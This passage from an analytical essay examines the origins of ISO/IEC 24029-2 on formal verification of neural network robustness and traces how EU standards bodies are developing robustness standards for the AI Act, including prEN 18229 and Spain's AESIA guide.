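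This reply is convincing for collision avoidance, where the network is small, its inputs have clear meanings and engineers know the right answers. It is less convincing for driving and medical imaging, even though ISO/IEC chose them as its first examples. Both rely mainly on images, so a car maker could collect thousands of local proofs and still not know whether the car recognises a child in fog. Part 2 can help with these systems, but proof can supply only a small part of the evidence that they are safe.

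### Did the French programmes cause the emphasis?

French influence is most plausible in the decision to write Part 2 at all. Arnault Ioualalen was editing the series and publicly connecting formal methods with safety before Confiance.ai existed. Ioualalen also spoke to DEEL's certification workgroup and could have heard there what aircraft and car makers needed.

The text contains little evidence that the programmes shaped it. If French manufacturers had supplied the examples, some would probably come from their own projects, such as weld inspection or runway detection, but neither appears in the clauses on the domain and the four robustness properties. Medical imaging, the first example, was outside Confiance.ai's main sectors. The collision-avoidance networks widely used in the field came from American researchers.

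International research explains more of the technical content than the French programmes do. For piecewise linear networks, ISO/IEC cite Fast-Lin and CROWN, two methods developed mainly in the United States. The method ISO/IEC describe for transformers closely resembles one by American and Chinese researchers. Abstract interpretation comes from France, but by 2022 research groups in several countries were applying it to neural networks. The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu had been a standard test since 2017, so an expert from almost any country would probably have thought of collision avoidance as an example.

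Interest in robustness was also international. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), by Wang, Ai and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing, covers more than 400 papers and 15 standards. It too introduces the subject with safety- and security-critical applications. Germany published one of those standards, DIN SPEC 92001-2, in 2020, before ISO/IEC published Part 1. It distinguishes deliberate attacks from ordinary corruption of data, including rotated or shifted images. The German document shows that there was interest in robustness outside France, but not that other countries wanted a separate standard on proof.

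Certification practice could explain the interest in safety without any French programme. Aviation authorities already accepted proofs about conventional software, so engineers in any country, such as those at Collins Aerospace, would naturally consider proofs for neural networks too. But certification rules seem unlikely to have influenced the standards directly, because aviation sets stricter requirements where a failure would be more dangerous. The standards' clauses on the domain and the four properties apply the same requirements to every use.

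The date of drafting mainly explains what Part 2 leaves out. ISO/IEC released the draft in May 2022, and voting closed that October, eight weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The published version describes transformers as having an encoder and a decoder, like the original 2017 design, while most large language models have only a decoder. A committee that started in 2024 would probably have written more about such models. But the date does not explain the safety-critical examples, because translation, recommendation and advertising systems were already common in 2022, and ISO/IEC could have chosen its main examples from those.

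These explanations are compatible. A French expert in formal methods, working in an international field whose researchers tested their tools on collision avoidance, could have produced much the same document without DEEL or Confiance.ai. The difficulty of exact verification would have favoured small networks anyway.

### What evidence could separate the explanations?

The medical, driving and collision-avoidance examples were already in the 2022 draft, so they must date from the earlier working or committee drafts rather than from the national comments on the 2022 draft. Comparing those earlier drafts would narrow down where the examples came from. If they were in the first working draft, the editor or the original proposal would be the most likely source. The case for the French programmes would be stronger if the examples appeared only after 2021, when Confiance.ai began and AFNOR received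 its mandate.

The changes made after the 2022 vote do not clearly favour small safety-critical systems. The requirement for clearly defined attributes became stricter, which suits such systems, but the definition of the transformer broadened the text. Even the stricter wording may only reflect drafting style.

The national comments would be better evidence, because they would link a proposed change to a country. If France asked for an aviation example, that would support the claim of French influence, especially if the comment's author worked on DEEL or Confiance.ai. Similar comments from the United States, Britain or Germany would suggest that the whole field shared this view. Meeting records could show who attended, who proposed each passage and whether anyone argued for statistical methods first.

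## What role does this work play in standards for the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, but companies do not yet have a European standard for meeting it. The ISO/IEC 24029 series has only a minor formal role. CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1, which contains no requirements, and apparently never adopted Part 2, the standard on formal methods. Their own standard on robustness became a separate project only in August 2026.

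### The legal duty and its dates

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system continues to learn after it enters service, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later learning.

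In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for robustness. For example, a company that sells software to rank job applicants cannot tell from Article 15 how often the ranking is allowed to change when an applicant rewords a sentence.

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), an association of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, such as medical devices.

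The Omnibus also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Commission can add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead. The Omnibus amends the EU's aviation regulation too, according to its full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Makers of aircraft and factory machines will therefore deal with the Act largely through their own sectors' rules, while recruitment software falls directly under Article 15.

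### What the Commission asked for

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. It may use other methods, but must then show that they are sufficient.

CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for such standards, known as M/593, in May 2023. The request covers ten subjects, and robustness is the seventh. As Tamponi and colleagues describe it, the standards should address risks common to all AI systems and, where relevant, add specifications for particular domains and uses. They should contain verifiable technical specifications, including test procedures. Where a standard cannot cover every purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

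CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of 30 April 2025. That October they adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard before citing it in the Official Journal, and only the citation creates the presumption of conformity.

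The standard on quality management, EN 18286, has completed this process. National members rejected the first draft in a public enquiry that ended in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC published a revised version by July, and the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. But EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so it cannot replace a standard on how to test robustness.

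### From one framework to five parts

JTC 21 originally planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" that would include robustness. The project began in March 2024, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The framework was to contain general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular users, domains or applications. JTC 21 could have developed it jointly with ISO and IEC but declined because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

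National experts received a working draft of the AI Trustworthiness Framework in November 2024. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) describes the draft as an entry point to more detailed standards on accuracy, data, logging and cybersecurity. That list includes no detailed standard on robustness, either from the ISO/IEC 24029 series or from Europe. StandICT.eu's undated appeal, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, said JTC 21 was "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects.

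In 2025 JTC 21 divided the framework into two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, the draft European standard prEN 18229-2, covered accuracy and robustness. The working group reviewed the last objections to Part 2 at the end of January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the final text was about to go to the Commission, after which the public enquiry would begin.

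That enquiry apparently never took place. In July a Luxembourg government overview, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), listed parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. JTC 21 then began separate projects for these two subjects on 4 August. The series now looks like this:

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Item in the Commission's request | Latest known stage |
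|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 3 | Enquiry draft issued in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | 4 | Draft listed by DIN for January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | 5 | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 6 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | 7 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The DIN entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. The draft due in January 2027 is therefore almost certainly the one on transparency.

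JTC 21 has not published a reason for the split, and its drafts are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that this secrecy has become a concern. The new structure is practical because each part now corresponds to one item of the request and can proceed when it is ready. The failed vote on quality management may also have made the committee wary of putting too much into one document.

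Neither of these explains why a text that the working group had nearly finished in January disappeared. The Commission may have asked for major changes when it saw the draft. That would fit the timing, but there is no direct evidence for it.

No text of Part 5 is public, and DIN gives no abstract, but the other parts offer some clues. The scopes of Parts 1, 2 and 4 all cover terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. The enquiry draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also has rules for choosing which events to log and an annex that relates the standard to the Act. None of the three scopes mentions the original framework's method for adapting requirements to particular domains. The method may still appear in the texts, but if it were left out, robustness would be the subject most affected.

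The schedule is tight. The Commission cited the quality management standard about a year after its enquiry opened in late 2025. At the same pace, a draft on robustness would have to go to enquiry around the end of 2026 to be cited before the duties apply in December 2027. JTC 21 can presumably save time by reusing much of the January text.

### The French participants

Patrick Bezombes, who promoted AFNOR's roadmap as chair of the French committee on AI, now has a role in the European framework. StandICT.eu lists him as a convenor in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry on transparency and in its entry on accuracy. The accuracy entry also lists Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug of Germany and Enrico Panai of France, who was a contact for the appeal for robustness experts.

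Bezombes and Jean Cross of Australia edit ISO/IEC 31303, on the basic concepts of trustworthiness, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. French experts are thus well placed in the committees, as AFNOR's mandate intended, but there is no public list of the people drafting Part 5.

Arnault Ioualalen's influence on European standards comes through ISO/IEC 24029, so it depends on whether and how European committees use that series. Ioualalen has no documented role in prEN 18229.

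### What happened to ISO/IEC 24029 in Europe

The European adoption of Part 1 in December 2023 had little legal effect. Part 1 is a technical report, so a company cannot gain a presumption of conformity by following it, although Tamponi and colleagues at one point call it a "harmonised standard".

Part 2 looked like a better candidate, because it contains requirements and JTC 21 had collaborated on it. After national bodies approved the ISO draft, there was a proposal for JTC 21 to adopt it, which BSI published for comment. The European entry, under the same title as the ISO/IEC standard, stops at stage 00.60, "close of review", on 10 January 2023. Stage codes beginning with 00 are for preliminary work, so the proposal never became a full European project, though the code does not indicate that it was rejected. Tamponi and colleagues confirm that CEN and CENELEC had still not adopted Part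 2 in late 2025, and there is no sign that they have since.

The reason the proposal stalled is not public. JTC 21's refusal to develop the trustworthiness framework with ISO and IEC came more than a year later, so it cannot have been the cause, but it helps explain why nobody revived the proposal. Once JTC 21 was writing its own requirements for all kinds of AI, a standard on one family of methods for neural networks was less useful to it. According to ETUC, CEN and CENELEC have also, since September 2025, postponed new AI projects that are not directly linked to the Commission's request.

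For logging, by contrast, SC 42 and JTC 21 developed ISO/IEC 24970 in parallel, and the European draft on logging lists it among the documents that form part of its own requirements. Part 5 could refer to ISO/IEC 24029 in the same way. The forthcoming ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods, might be the more useful reference, since these methods suit more networks than formal proof does. Until Part 5 includes such a reference, a company can offer a proof that follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 as evidence of robustness, but has to persuade an assessor that it is relevant to Article 15.

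### "Lost in Vagueness"

Even a finished European standard may leave providers unsure what to test. Tamponi and colleagues (Leiden, Inria and Oxford) argue that "robustness" is too vague to assess until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

A filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector as long as it catches most shoplifters. An assessor who measures only the drop in overall accuracy would miss the errors that matter in each case.

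The relevant changes depend on what Tamponi and colleagues call three contextual drivers: the use case, the data and the model. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but perhaps not for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Images may be blurred or taken in bad weather, whereas text may contain typing errors and changes of style. The model's design also matters, because batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, can make a network more accurate but easier to attack.

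Their main example compares two studies of convolutional networks for medical images. In one, researchers used six kinds of adversarial attack on a network that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the other, they trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured how much worse the network became at separating positive from negative cases, but under entirely different conditions. A standard that only required "robustness testing" could accept either test for either system.

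The example shows only what two research teams chose to study, and a hospital might well need both tests. The kidney-cancer network would also receive slides from unfamiliar laboratories, and someone could tamper with an X-ray. But a provider with limited time has to choose between the tests, and a general standard gives little help.

Tamponi and colleagues criticise the ISO/IEC 24029 series for covering only neural networks and treating them as a uniform group. They consider Part 3 promising but doubt that a single document can provide enough detail. They propose a system with several layers:

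- Horizontal standards, which apply to every sector, would define common terms and principles.
- Standards for each domain would list the likely perturbations, their causes and ways to reduce their effects at each stage of the life cycle.
- The European standards organisations would maintain a repository of tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could add methods and experience.
- Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions, would cater for the needs of particular sectors.

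For instance, a domain standard for industrial inspection could explain how to measure blur from a vibrating production line and set a limit for it. The description of Renault's weld-inspection task specified blur only as "variable".

### The case for horizontal standards

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, takes the opposite view. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it favours a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific provisions only when strictly necessary. But it also wants these requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide providers in choosing tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

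A general standard is more feasible than has been suggested, because it can require a provider to examine the context of use without describing every context itself. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 does this by requiring an organisation to justify its thresholds. The same rule works for welds, loan applications and new uses of AI that have no domain standard yet.

Separate standards for every high-risk domain would also need many more specialists, and JTC 21 has struggled to finish even its general standards and had to advertise for robustness experts. Tamponi and colleagues accept that horizontal standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. Their repository would be quicker to update, but companies might use it to promote methods that make their own products look good, and its informal entries would not give a presumption of conformity.

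EASA already has separate objectives for normal and adverse inputs in aviation, and JTC 21 is preparing a standard on evaluating computer vision systems.

Requiring companies to justify their own thresholds works only if someone competent examines the justification. In aviation, an authority does this, but under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own conformity. The criticism in *Lost in Vagueness* is therefore strongest for systems such as recruitment software, where a vague standard could allow a company to choose an easy test and then approve the result itself.

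### Spain's interim guide

Companies that cannot wait for Part 5 can use a guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025). It grew out of the country's pilot sandbox and is not legally binding. AESIA recommends that providers define robustness metrics for their system, verify and validate it against them, monitor it in use and prepare backup plans. If a system can no longer operate within safe limits, it should be able to stop in a controlled way. The guide gives separate advice for systems that continue to learn.

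The vocabulary in AESIA's guide almost certainly comes from Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029. The guide uses the same four properties (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and the same example of a car image rotated by 5 degrees. But it applies the properties to more than neural networks, including decision trees and rule-based systems. For an AI-controlled insulin pump, for example, sensitivity concerns whether the dose stays within the manufacturer's recommended limits when the inputs vary.

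AESIA's two running examples are a system for promoting employees and software that identifies false reports. For the software, the worst mistake is to dismiss a true report as false. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5 per cent of the words in each using a broad Spanish vocabulary, and measures how much the system's output varies.

This test is easy to run, but it covers only a few of the possible variants. Random changes can also alter the meaning. Removing the word "not", for example, may make a different label correct, so the tester has to check whether the new report should keep its original label.

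AESIA names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. That number now refers to the transparency standard, so AESIA needs to correct the reference in the update it has promised to make following the Digital Omnibus.
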